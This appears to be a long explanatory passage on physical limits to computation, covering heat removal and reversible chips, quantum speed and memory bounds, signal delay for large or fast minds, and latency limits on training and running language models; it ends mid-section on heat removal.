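Heat has to leave a computer through its surface, and a large object has less surface for its volume than a small one. Earley shows how this limits the total speed of a machine with surface area A and volume V, confirming and strengthening an earlier result by Frank.

In an ordinary computer, each operation gives off at least a fixed amount of heat, so the number of operations per second can grow only in proportion to A. Once the machine is large enough, only as much material as an outer shell would contain can compute, and the rest must stay idle or serve as memory.

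A reversible computer can use its whole volume V by running more slowly. If each part takes f steps per second, the whole computer's speed is proportional to Vf. The heat per step is proportional to f, so the total heat produced per second is proportional to Vf². The surface can remove heat only in proportion to its area A, so f can be at most proportional to √(A/V), and the total speed at most proportional to √(AV).

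The total speed of a spherical computer grows as the square of its radius if the computer is ordinary, and as the radius to the power 2.5 if it is reversible. If the radius increases a hundredfold, the ordinary machine becomes 10,000 times faster and the reversible one 100,000 times faster. But the reversible machine then needs a million times as much working hardware, and each part runs at a tenth of its former speed.

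A computer that gave off no heat would do better still, since its speed could grow in proportion to V. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described such a machine, which computes with perfectly hard balls colliding on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would be enough to randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the errors would discard information and so give off heat.

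Earley finds that quantum computers face the same limit. In her model, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last correction, so frequent corrections keep errors rare. But corrections use some of the machine's energy, and the best compromise again gives a speed proportional to √(AV). At astronomical sizes, gravity reduces the advantage of reversible machines, but the advantage disappears only near the size of the visible universe.

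### The Ice River test chip

Frank worked on reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s, but industry had little interest while ordinary chips were improving exponentially. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), he left the field for a while and opened an internet café. He later returned to it at Sandia National Laboratories, and in 2024 he joined Vaire Computing, a London start-up whose chief technology officer is Earley.

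Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. According to Frank, it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers energy. That supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth as it does in a pendulum. Vaire had the chip made with an older, conventional 22-nanometre process.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports "recovery factors" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. The factor is the energy an ordinary power supply would lose in driving the circuit, divided by the energy the resonator loses. The resonator therefore loses 44% less energy than an ordinary supply when driving the capacitors and 29% less when driving the adder, which matches Science News's figure of around 30%. The adder is the better guide to what a computer might save, because an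 array of capacitors does no calculation.

These are Vaire's own measurements, which Earley reported, and no one appears to have checked them independently. They also fall short of the company's expectations. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that Vaire's initial tests of components suggested a saving of half, and simulations had predicted a recovery factor of 2.

The comparison is also narrow. Ice River ran at 500 megahertz, while consumer processors run at 3 to 4 gigahertz. An ordinary circuit running as slowly as Ice River could also save energy by using a lower voltage. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had focused on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple. The company's second chip is meant to improve the logic and come closer to ordinary chips in power, performance and area.

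Ice River shows that a chip made with an ordinary production process can recover some of its energy while it calculates. But a factor of 1.41 is only about 0.15 orders of magnitude, while present chips are 6.5 orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead.

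Little of the progress since then has been demonstrated in hardware. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept, and the articles Vaire lists up to September 2026 include no newer test result. FirstPrinciples gives 2027 or 2028 as the target for a competitive chip.

Reversible computing may prove useful sooner in the circuits that control very cold quantum computers. DeBenedictis (2026) argues that available or near-term technology could make some of these circuits reversible. Saving energy is especially valuable there because removing the heat takes many times more energy than the circuits use.

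### Does reversible computing remove the energy limit?

Reversible computing can in principle avoid the minimum energy loss of kT ln 2 per discarded bit. AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025), the description of a talk by Vaire, presents it as a way to "decouple energy use from compute growth". But a working computer still has to erase some information, and saving energy this way takes more time or more hardware.

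Bennett's method leaves the inputs and the answer in memory, and the computer must eventually clear them to make room for new ones. Compressing them first reduces the energy this takes. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* shows that the minimum number of bits the computer must erase is roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce them. Clearing a million zeros therefore takes almost no energy, but a million random bits can't be compressed, so clearing them takes the full amount.

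Correcting errors also requires erasure, but this takes little energy if errors are rare. If one bit operation in a million goes wrong at random, each operation adds about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty, and removing it takes at least about 0.00002 kT ln 2 of energy. This minimum for correcting errors is about 47,000 times lower than the minimum for erasing a bit in every operation. Real error correction would take more, because the circuits that find the errors also use energy.

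Running slowly is a serious disadvantage for serial work. A serial calculation with 10^15 steps takes about 12 days at one gigahertz. Slowing the clock to one megahertz would cut the energy per step a thousandfold, but the calculation would take 32 years, and extra chips wouldn't speed it up. Konopik and colleagues find that at high clock speeds, the difference in energy between ideal reversible and ordinary serial computers becomes negligible. Highly parallel work, including much of what AI chips do, has more to gain from reversible computing.

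Parallel work needs more hardware instead, which can cost more than the electricity saved. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and uses one kilowatt, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running it for five years takes about $3,500 of electricity. Two ideal adiabatic chips at half speed would save half of that, about $1,750, but the second chip would cost another $30,000. At such prices, slowing down makes sense only where power or cooling is so scarce that the owner couldn't run more chips at full speed.

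## The maximum speed and memory of a given mass

A reversible computer can give off very little heat by running slowly, but it still needs energy to run. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can compute, and physics also limits how much information the system can hold. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies both limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, and finds that it could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on 10^31 bits.

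### Energy and the speed of change

A computer calculates by passing from one state to another. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the change takes a minimum time. A system with average energy E needs at least

t = πħ/2E

to reach a state that a measurement can distinguish from the first with certainty. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second. E is the energy above the ground state, the lowest energy the system can have.

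In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of states with different energies. Each part of the combination oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy, and the system changes because the parts drift out of step. If the part with energy E_n has weight p_n, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t has two components, Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) and −Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ). The two states are fully distinguishable only when both components are zero. Margolus and Levitin use the fact that for any x of zero or more,

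cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

If we replace x with E_n t/ħ and average over all the parts, the cosines and sines become the two components of the overlap. When both are zero, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so the minimum time is πħ/(2E).

The fastest possible system is an equal combination of energy 0 and energy 2E. After a time πħ/2E, the higher-energy part has completed half an oscillation, and the system is in a state distinguishable from the first. After the same time again, it returns to its original state. A system that passes through a long series of different states can change at most half as fast. One joule therefore allows 6 × 10^33 changes per second between two states, or 3 × 10^33 in a long series. Lloyd uses the higher figure because flipping a bit involves only two states, but notes that more complicated operations run at half the speed.

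Earlier theorems gave a minimum time based on the spread of a system's energies. They didn't limit the speed of a system with a given average energy, because the spread could be arbitrarily large.

Some quantum computers that store a bit in the spin of an atomic nucleus already reach the limit, flipping the bit as fast as the energy of its interaction with a magnetic field allows. Ordinary chips are far slower. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, which would be enough to flip a bit in 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds. One clock cycle of a 4-gigahertz processor lasts about 150 million times longer.

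### The energy in one kilogram

By E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, about as much energy as 21 megatons of TNT releases. Multiplying this by 2/πħ gives Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. That is more than 10^34 times the top speed of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, although each of the chip's floating-point operations consists of many elementary operations.

Lloyd gives two reasons why ordinary computers are so much slower. Nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't used for computing. They also use billions of electrons to represent a single bit, which makes them reliable and easier to manufacture.

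The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had made a similar estimate in 1962. He assumed that a computer represents bits by energy levels, and that closer levels take longer to distinguish. This gave a maximum of mc²/h bits per second, where h is 2πħ. For one kilogram that is 1.4 × 10^50, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Bremermann called the limit a conjecture. Lloyd notes that critics objected to Bremermann's use of the uncertainty principle, which doesn't imply that measuring an energy precisely must take a long time.

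Bremermann wanted to show that faster computers alone would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities. Chess, for example, has around 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit since the planet formed, would have processed only about 10^92 bits.

### Dividing the energy among more processors

Adding processors without adding energy doesn't raise a computer's maximum total speed. If N logic gates share energy E equally, each has E/N and can do at most 2E/πħN operations per second, so the maximum total is 2E/πħ for any number of gates. One gate with a joule of energy could do at most 6 × 10^33 operations per second, while a thousand gates sharing that joule could do at most 6 × 10^30 each.

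The division of energy among gates still affects the kind of work the machine can do. A serial task runs fastest when a few gates have most of the energy. A parallel task can use many slower gates spread over a larger volume.

### How much information fits in a litre

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory while studying black holes, objects so dense that not even light can escape. An object that falls into a black hole takes its entropy with it. If a small object with little energy could have unlimited entropy, dropping it in would reduce the total entropy outside by more than the growth of the black hole could make up for, breaking the second law of thermodynamics. The Bekenstein bound prevents this. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

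2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

This formula gives Sandberg's figure of 1.6 × 10^42 bits for one kilogram in one litre. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* also uses the bound to derive a speed limit like Bremermann's. The number of bits in a region is at most proportional to RE, and getting them out takes about R/c. Dividing the number of bits by the time cancels R, so the maximum rate is proportional to the energy E.

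Proving the bound took decades, partly because the usual measure of entropy is infinite for any region of space in quantum field theory. The rigorous version uses relative entropy, which measures how well an observer in the region can tell its contents apart from empty space. Horacio Casini published a proof in 2008. According to *Monotonicity of the Relative Entropy and the Two-sided Bogoliubov Inequality* (2025), his argument fails for general quantum field theories, but a more rigorous proof followed. *Bounding relative entropy for non-unitary excitations in quantum field theory* (2026) credits Roberto Longo with a recent proof that the bound holds for relative entropy itself.

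It is less clear whether the Bekenstein bound limits every kind of information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea that it does "folklore rather than established fact". They studied a sender who can see all of space and an accelerating receiver who can see only part of it. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but not for "zero-bits", a weaker resource that can help to identify quantum states. When the researchers also restricted the sender's region and energy, the bound held for zero-bits too. A self-contained computer writes and reads its memory within the same region, so the bound probably applies to it.

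Lloyd's figure for memory is far lower because he calculates the entropy the energy would have in a form physicists understand. Like Sandberg, he treats the litre as a box of light at a single temperature. Fitting an energy E of 9 × 10^16 joules into the box requires a temperature T of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvins. The entropy of light is 4E/3T, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other particles would raise this figure only slightly, since even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would increase it only tenfold.

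All the matter in such a machine would have turned into radiation and hot particles, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Its pressure would be around a thousand times that at the centre of the Sun, and no known material could contain it.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter, which has about 10^25 atomic nuclei that could each store one bit. It could do around 10^40 operations per second using the natural electrical forces between nuclei and electrons. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, because reading even 10^23 bits at a trillion bits per second would take about 3,000 years.

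### Energy held and energy lost

The Margolus–Levitin theorem and the Landauer limit both relate energy to computing, but the theorem concerns energy that must be present while the computer works, and the Landauer limit concerns energy that the computer turns into heat. Erasing 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature turns at least one joule into heat. One joule held in the logic gates allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations every second for as long as it stays there. Lloyd describes this energy as moving from a store such as a battery into a gate and returning to the store after the operation.

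The energy that must be present to flip a bit depends on how fast it flips, while the Landauer limit depends on temperature. Flipping a bit in a billionth of a second requires 1.7 × 10^-25 joules, about 25,000 times less than kT at room temperature. The required energy exceeds kT at that temperature only when the flip takes less than about 4 × 10^-14 seconds.

Even a reversible computer gives off heat when it corrects errors. Lloyd's one-litre machine could radiate this heat fast enough only if it made fewer than about one error in 10 billion operations. Even then, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and replace all its energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that it would have to run below its maximum speed. Reilly and Lloyd add that, however rare errors are, the number of clean bits needed to correct them grows in proportion to the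 length of the computation.

### Compressing the computer into a black hole

In the one-litre machine, a bit can flip about 10 billion times while a signal crosses from one side to the other. The machine is therefore highly parallel, because distant parts can't exchange signals at every step. Making the machine smaller shortens the delay. Lloyd considers the limiting case, in which a kilogram of matter is compressed into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres.

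| | Ordinary matter | One litre of radiation | Black hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^40 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Memory in bits | 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Time to flip a bit | 10^-15 s | 4 × 10^-20 s | 7 × 10^-35 s |
| Time for a signal to cross | 3 × 10^-10 s | 3 × 10^-10 s | 1.6 × 10^-35 s |

The total speed stays the same because the energy does. Memory falls to about what 20,000 Jalapeño chips can use, which is exactly the Bekenstein bound for a region that small. Fewer bits share the same energy, so each bit flips faster. A signal can travel around the black hole in less time than a bit takes to flip, so every bit can affect every other within one operation, making the machine fully serial.

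Black holes lose energy through Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for 10^32 operations. A simpler formula in Reilly and Lloyd's paper gives 8 × 10^-17 seconds. The difference depends largely on how many kinds of particle the black hole can emit, which nobody knows at such high temperatures.

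The speed limit and the radius follow from well-tested theories, but using the black hole as a computer depends on several things that physicists have not settled:

- The information that went in has to come out again in the Hawking radiation. Many physicists expect this, but a full account needs a theory of quantum gravity, which doesn't yet exist.
- The matter that forms the black hole has to act as a program. This requires knowing what happens to information at the black hole's surface.
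- Someone has to read the answer. It becomes available only after about half the black hole's lifetime, and decoding it may take an impractically large computation.

Reilly and Lloyd also doubt that the machine could correct its errors. A black hole performs far more operations than it has bits, so even rare errors would soon fill its memory. By their formula, a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate only about one error in 10^15 operations. Compressing a kilogram that far is also well beyond any known technology.

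### Computing without reaching a new state at every step

The theorem limits how quickly a system can reach distinguishable states. Lloyd's limit on computing also assumes that every operation must take the system to a distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this assumption can fail.

Jordan's quantum computer has a register that works as a clock, recording how many gates of a program the computer has applied. The clock holds a wide range of numbers at once, each paired with the state the program has reached after that many gates. As the computer runs, the whole range moves forward, like a long train that still covers almost the same stretch of track after moving a few metres. One more gate therefore barely changes the computer's overall state. The program begins and ends with extra gates that do nothing, so the real calculation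 hasn't begun when the computer starts and has almost certainly finished when it stops.

The computer passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many gates the program has. The number of operations per second per joule grows in proportion to the program's length, without bound. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example, in which one qubit solves a problem faster than the speed limit allows for classical hardware.

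Neither result contradicts the theorem, and Lloyd's limit holds for a computer that reaches a new distinguishable state at every step, as ordinary digital computers do. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) still describes the theorem as a limit on operations per second. But energy alone doesn't limit the speed of every possible computer, so 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is not a maximum for all of them.

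Jordan has not shown how to build an arbitrarily fast machine. In his simplest design, longer programs run more slowly, but their energy falls more steeply than their speed. Running them faster at constant energy would require stronger forces between the quantum bits. Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid the need for stronger forces, and whether such a computer could work reliably despite noise and manufacturing faults.

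Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely and suggests that other physical limits could restore a maximum. An operation on two neighbouring quantum bits takes at least as long as light needs to travel between them, which is about 3 × 10^-19 seconds if they are a tenth of a nanometre apart. With one quantum bit per atom, a kilogram of ordinary matter could do no more than roughly 10^43 operations per second, whatever its energy. He cautions against extending this argument to the densities of black holes, where it is unclear what distance between two quantum bits would mean.

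## Signal delay and the size of a fast computer

Light travels about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz clock. If a processor requests data from a memory chip 10 centimetres away, at least two cycles pass before the data arrive. The wait is longer in practice because signals in wires and optical fibres travel more slowly than light in empty space. Latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, increases with distance, so designers must trade a computer's size against its speed.

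### How delay grows with the number of parts

Suppose a computer has n parts, each with a volume v. All the parts within a distance r of any chosen part have to fit into a sphere of radius r, whose volume is 4πr³/3. A sphere that holds all n parts needs a radius of at least

r = (3nv/4π)^(1/3).

Some part of the computer must therefore be at least this far from the chosen one. A signal between them takes at least r/c, where c is the speed of light, so the delay grows at least as fast as the cube root of n. If the parts lie flat, as on a chip, the smallest circle that could hold them has radius √(na/π), where a is the area of each part, so the delay grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

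With parts one millimetre across and a 3-gigahertz clock, the minimum delays from the centre to the edge are:

| Number of parts | Radius of a ball | Delay in cycles | Radius of a flat disc | Delay in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 mm | 0.06 | 18 mm | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 6.2 cm | 0.6 | 56 cm | 5.6 |
| 1 billion | 62 cm | 6.2 | 18 m | 178 |

For a given volume, a ball has the smallest longest-signal delay of any shape. Real machines have longer delays because they need space for wires and cooling between the parts. The average delay grows at the same rate as the longest one, since about half of a ball's volume lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

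### Which calculations slow down

In simple theories of parallel computing, every message takes the same time. A million processors can then add a million numbers in 20 rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Twice as many numbers would need only one more round. In a physical machine, however, the last rounds combine results from opposite sides of the machine, so the total time grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of processors. The same is true of any calculation whose result depends on data from every part of the machine.

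Beyond some size, extra parts make such a calculation slower. If one part alone would take a time W, then n parts take roughly

W/n + d × n^(1/3),

where d is the time light needs to cross the radius of a one-part machine. The total is smallest when n is (3W/d)^(3/4). Suppose the task is to add a trillion numbers, and each one-millimetre part adds one number per cycle. The best machine has about 100 billion parts and takes 13 nanoseconds, not counting the final additions that combine the partial sums. A machine with a trillion parts, one for each number, would take 21 nanoseconds.

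Signal delay also slows the sorting of a large list, because many items have to move from one side of the machine to the other. It slows a weather simulation much less. The air in each region depends on the neighbouring regions at the previous time step, so most messages travel only a short distance, however large the machine is. Tasks that are independent of one another don't need to exchange messages.

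Adding shortcuts to the network doesn't remove the problem. In a design called a hypercube, each of a million processors has direct links to 20 others, and any message can reach its destination in at most 20 links. But some processors are at least 6.2 centimetres apart, so the links on the path between them must average at least 3 millimetres. With a billion processors, the same reasoning gives 30 links averaging at least 2 centimetres. Vitányi (1988) discusses this problem in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, which covers machines built from many processors.

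### How large a fast mind can be

A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 120 metres per second. A signal therefore takes about 1.25 milliseconds to cross it. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so an electronic mind running at human speed could be that wide without longer internal delays than a brain.

A mind that runs faster can tolerate less signal delay. If it runs k times as fast, its computer can be at most 375/k kilometres wide for a signal to cross it in the same subjective time (time as the mind experiences it).

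Sandberg allows a larger size. He points out that the human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and he puts the limit for a human-speed mind at 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second. Both limits shrink in proportion to the speed-up:

| Speed-up | Width with the same crossing delay as a brain | Width by Sandberg's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 km | 30,000 km |
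| 1,000 | 375 m | 30 km |
| 1 million | 37.5 cm | 30 m |
| 1 billion | 0.4 mm | 3 cm |

Sandberg's limit is the better guide if distant regions need to exchange signals only once during a single thought, but the stricter limit is better if they have to exchange many signals one after another.

Signal delay leaves a lot of room for speeding up a human-sized mind. Light is 2.5 million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, so a machine the size of a brain could run 2.5 million times faster than the brain before signal delay limited it more. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in speed cuts the maximum width by a factor of ten and the maximum volume by a factor of a thousand, so the machine needs either denser hardware or fewer parts.

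### The outside world at a million times human speed

Light takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface. A person would barely notice that delay, but a mind running a million times faster would experience it as about 18.5 hours.

| Distance | Light's travel time | At 1,000 times human speed | At a million times | At a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a 10 m room | 33 ns | 33 µs | 0.03 s | 33 s |
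| To the far side of the Earth | 67 ms | 67 s | 18.5 hours | 2.1 years |
| Across Jupiter | 0.47 s | 8 minutes | 5.4 days | 15 years |
| From the Earth to the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 5.8 days | 16 years | 16,000 years |

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on fast minds, describes a million-fold speedup. A subjective year would pass about every 30 seconds, and light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner. Conversation without noticeable delays would be possible only within the same building. Reaching a distant internet site would seem to take a day or two, because real networks are slower than light.

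Data would also arrive more slowly. A connection that carries a gigabyte per second would deliver only a kilobyte per subjective second. More cables can make up for the lost bandwidth, but they can't shorten the delay set by the speed of light.

The essay argues that such delays would cause cultures to drift apart, as they did when news travelled on foot or by horse, because new ideas would develop locally much faster than they could spread. It compares the million-fold case to the Roman Empire and concludes that at a billion-fold speed-up, global governments and markets would be unlikely or impossible.

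The Roman comparison seems exaggerated. A message that takes a day or two to go around the world is much faster than Roman mail, which could take weeks to cross the empire. The comparison fits better at a speed-up of a billion, when the same message would take years. Even then, slow communication wouldn't necessarily prevent central government, since historical empires survived delays of months by leaving everyday decisions to local governors.

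A commenter on the essay notes that an electronic mind could slow itself down until a long journey seemed acceptably short. The same would work for a long wait for a reply, but other minds running at full speed would get far ahead in the meantime.

### Why large minds would divide into parts

Sandberg defines S as the time a signal takes to cross a machine divided by the time the machine takes to complete one step. S is about 1 for the human brain. A machine with a much higher S can't work as a single tightly connected unit, because each part completes many steps before signals from the others reach it.

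S depends on how fast a computer's parts switch as well as on its size. Besides Zeus, his planet-sized diamond computer, Sandberg imagined Uranos, a swarm of computers around a star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. Messages within the swarm take 11 minutes on average, which is several hundred trillion switching times. A third machine, Chronos, is a ball of extremely dense matter about 100 kilometres in size. It is far smaller than the other two, but its parts switch so quickly that it has the highest S of the three, around 10^20.

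Sandberg suggests that a large mind could deal with these delays as the human brain does. People react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because fast local systems handle most perception and movement, while slower systems supervise them and step in when necessary. People often become conscious of an action only several hundred milliseconds after the fast systems have begun it, yet they experience themselves as a single mind. A larger mind might have more levels, each slower than the one below.

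Signal delay strongly shapes the design of Zeus. A signal in Zeus can travel about 0.3 millimetres in one switching time, so Sandberg divides the machine into units of that width, each with an S of 1. Every unit has around 100 links. Only about one link in a hundred leads to a distant unit, but these long links take up some 2,200 times as much space as the units. The units form a shell 1,350 metres thick around a planet-sized ball of cables.

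Zeus as a whole could still respond as fast as a person. A signal takes only about 0.06 seconds to cross its 18,000 kilometres, and people take at least 0.15 seconds to react. A signal would take about half a second to cross a machine the size of Jupiter. If that machine's local parts each thought a million times faster than a human, sending a question to the opposite side and getting a reply would take 11 subjective days. The parts would have to make most decisions alone and coordinate only occasionally.

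This works well if the mind can divide its work into pieces that rarely depend on one another. Sandberg offers his many-level mind as a conjecture, and the brain is only weak evidence for it, since the brain's S is about 1. Nobody knows how well a mind would work if its parts took billions of steps between messages, and it might be more like a society than a single thinker.

### How much of the delay in AI hardware is due to light

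Light causes only a small part of the delay in present AI hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give typical delays for Nvidia's GPUs. The table compares them with the time light takes to cover distances inside a data centre:

| Source of delay | Time | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Light crossing a 2-metre rack | 0.007 µs | 2 m |
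| Light passing through 100 metres of fibre | 0.5 µs | 150 m |
| One message between machines over InfiniBand, a fast network | about 1 µs | 300 m |
| The smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 GPU | 4.5 µs | 1.4 km |
| Combining results from 8 GPUs in one machine | about 10 µs | 3 km |

Matrix multiplication, which multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, makes up most of the work in language models. On the A100 GPU, every matrix multiplication below a certain size takes 4.5 microseconds because of fixed overheads in the software and the chip. Most of the other delays come from network equipment and from the procedures GPUs use to exchange data. Engineers can reduce all of these delays, but they can reduce the delay set by the speed of light only by moving the parts closer together.

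### The latency limit on training

Training a language model takes a long series of updates. In each update, the GPUs process a batch of text and then adjust the model's numerical parameters. The next update uses the adjusted parameters, so it can't start until the previous one finishes. Within an update, the calculation passes through the model's layers one after another. More GPUs can share the work in each layer, but the layers and updates must still run in sequence.

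Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest training run that could finish in three months. They assumed a model with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and a delay of 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Each layer needs two multiplications in sequence on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. That makes 400 in total, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
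2. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion updates, which process 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
3. A widely used rule for efficient training calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model can have up to 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
4. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives a total of roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

That was about five orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the time. Typical multiplications in training took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a delay of a few microseconds hardly mattered.

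Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, would become a problem much earlier. As a training run spreads over more GPUs, each GPU has to exchange more data for the same amount of calculation, and eventually spends much of its time waiting. For Nvidia's H100 GPU, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to start falling noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Cutting all latencies to a tenth would raise that point only to 10^29, and connecting all the GPUs with Nvidia's fastest links would raise it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31, because either improvement alone leaves the other problem in place.

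These figures are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. The latency limit is proportional to the square of

batch size / (number of layers × delay per multiplication),

so doubling the batch size would quadruple the limit. Larger batches let the GPUs do more work in parallel between updates. But beyond a critical size, they improve each update very little, because the batch already gives a precise estimate of how the parameters should change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical size grows slowly, as the sixth root of the computing power used in training. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek have reported growth closer to the cube root. If that holds for very large models, efficiency would start to fall only at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The greatest uncertainty therefore concerns how models learn, and engineers may be able to change the number of layers too.

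Nobody has yet tested the forecast at full scale. At the growth rate of 2024, training runs would reach 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027. The hardware has already changed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with the company's fastest links, while the standard H100 machines in the study joined eight. But the underlying problems remain, and *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of the limits on machine-learning hardware, still includes separate limits for network capacity and for the operations that combine results across chips. Reading training text from storage, by contrast, usually needs less than a megabyte per second.

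Cost would probably stop a training run before latency did. A run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP in three months would need about three billion H100s working at full speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

If someone built such a machine, the speed of light would matter more as the other delays shrank. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider 0.9 microseconds per multiplication a generous lower limit for anything like present technology, which would raise the latency limit a hundredfold. Travel through 100 metres of fibre would then account for more than half of the delay, so engineers would have to place the GPUs that communicate most often close together.

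### What limits the speed of writing

Latency already matters when a trained model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPUs have to read the model's parameters from memory and run the calculation through all the layers.

Several GPUs can share the reading, but they then have to combine their results several times per layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token on N GPUs:

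layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + M/N,

where M is the time one GPU would need to read the whole model. The 4 is the number of times the GPUs combine results in each layer, and the 2 µs comes from a delay of one microsecond per message in each of two rounds. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, M is about 42 milliseconds on an H100. The formula then gives:

| GPUs | Reading memory | Combining results | Tokens per second |
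|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 GPUs. With more, combining the results adds more time than is saved on reading, just as extra parts eventually slowed the addition of a trillion numbers. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs served this model at about 150 tokens per second.

Text generation speeds up less than proportionally as memory bandwidth increases. Groq's AI chips each had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, but Groq generated text only two to three times faster than the best provider using Nvidia's chips. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by 20% or less with short texts. Bandwidth matters more with long texts, because the GPUs also have to read a large store of intermediate results for every token.

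Newer chips have also increased total computing power much more than the speed at which a language model generates text. A machine with eight H100s can do about eight times as many operations per second as one with eight V100s, Nvidia's chip from two generations earlier. But in Erdil's more detailed model, the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 to 152 tokens per second.

Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large generates text half as fast. Measurements on Google's PaLM models fit this well. The version with 8 billion parameters took 4 milliseconds per token, and the one with 540 billion took 32.

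Speculative decoding reduces the number of serial steps. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The rule for accepting tokens keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly as they would be if the large model had written it alone. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted, Erdil's model predicts that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises the cost per token by about 12%.

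The travel time of light is still a minor part of the delay. The formula allows one microsecond for each message between GPUs, while light crosses a 2-metre rack in less than a hundredth of that. If the only delay were the time light takes to travel 10 metres per message, the formula would give about 2,000 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, using around 250 GPUs with the same memory speed. That is nearly nine times the maximum in the table, and placing the GPUs closer together would raise it further.

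## Supplying power and removing heat

Placing chips closer together shortens the delay between them, but it also packs their heat into a smaller space. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If the heat leaves more slowly than the machine produces it, the machine gets hotter until it fails.

### Why a compact computer overheats

A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Suppose a ball of radius R gives off p watts per cubic metre. Its total heat is p × 4πR³/3 and its surface area is 4πR², so each square metre of surface has to pass

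pR/3 watts.

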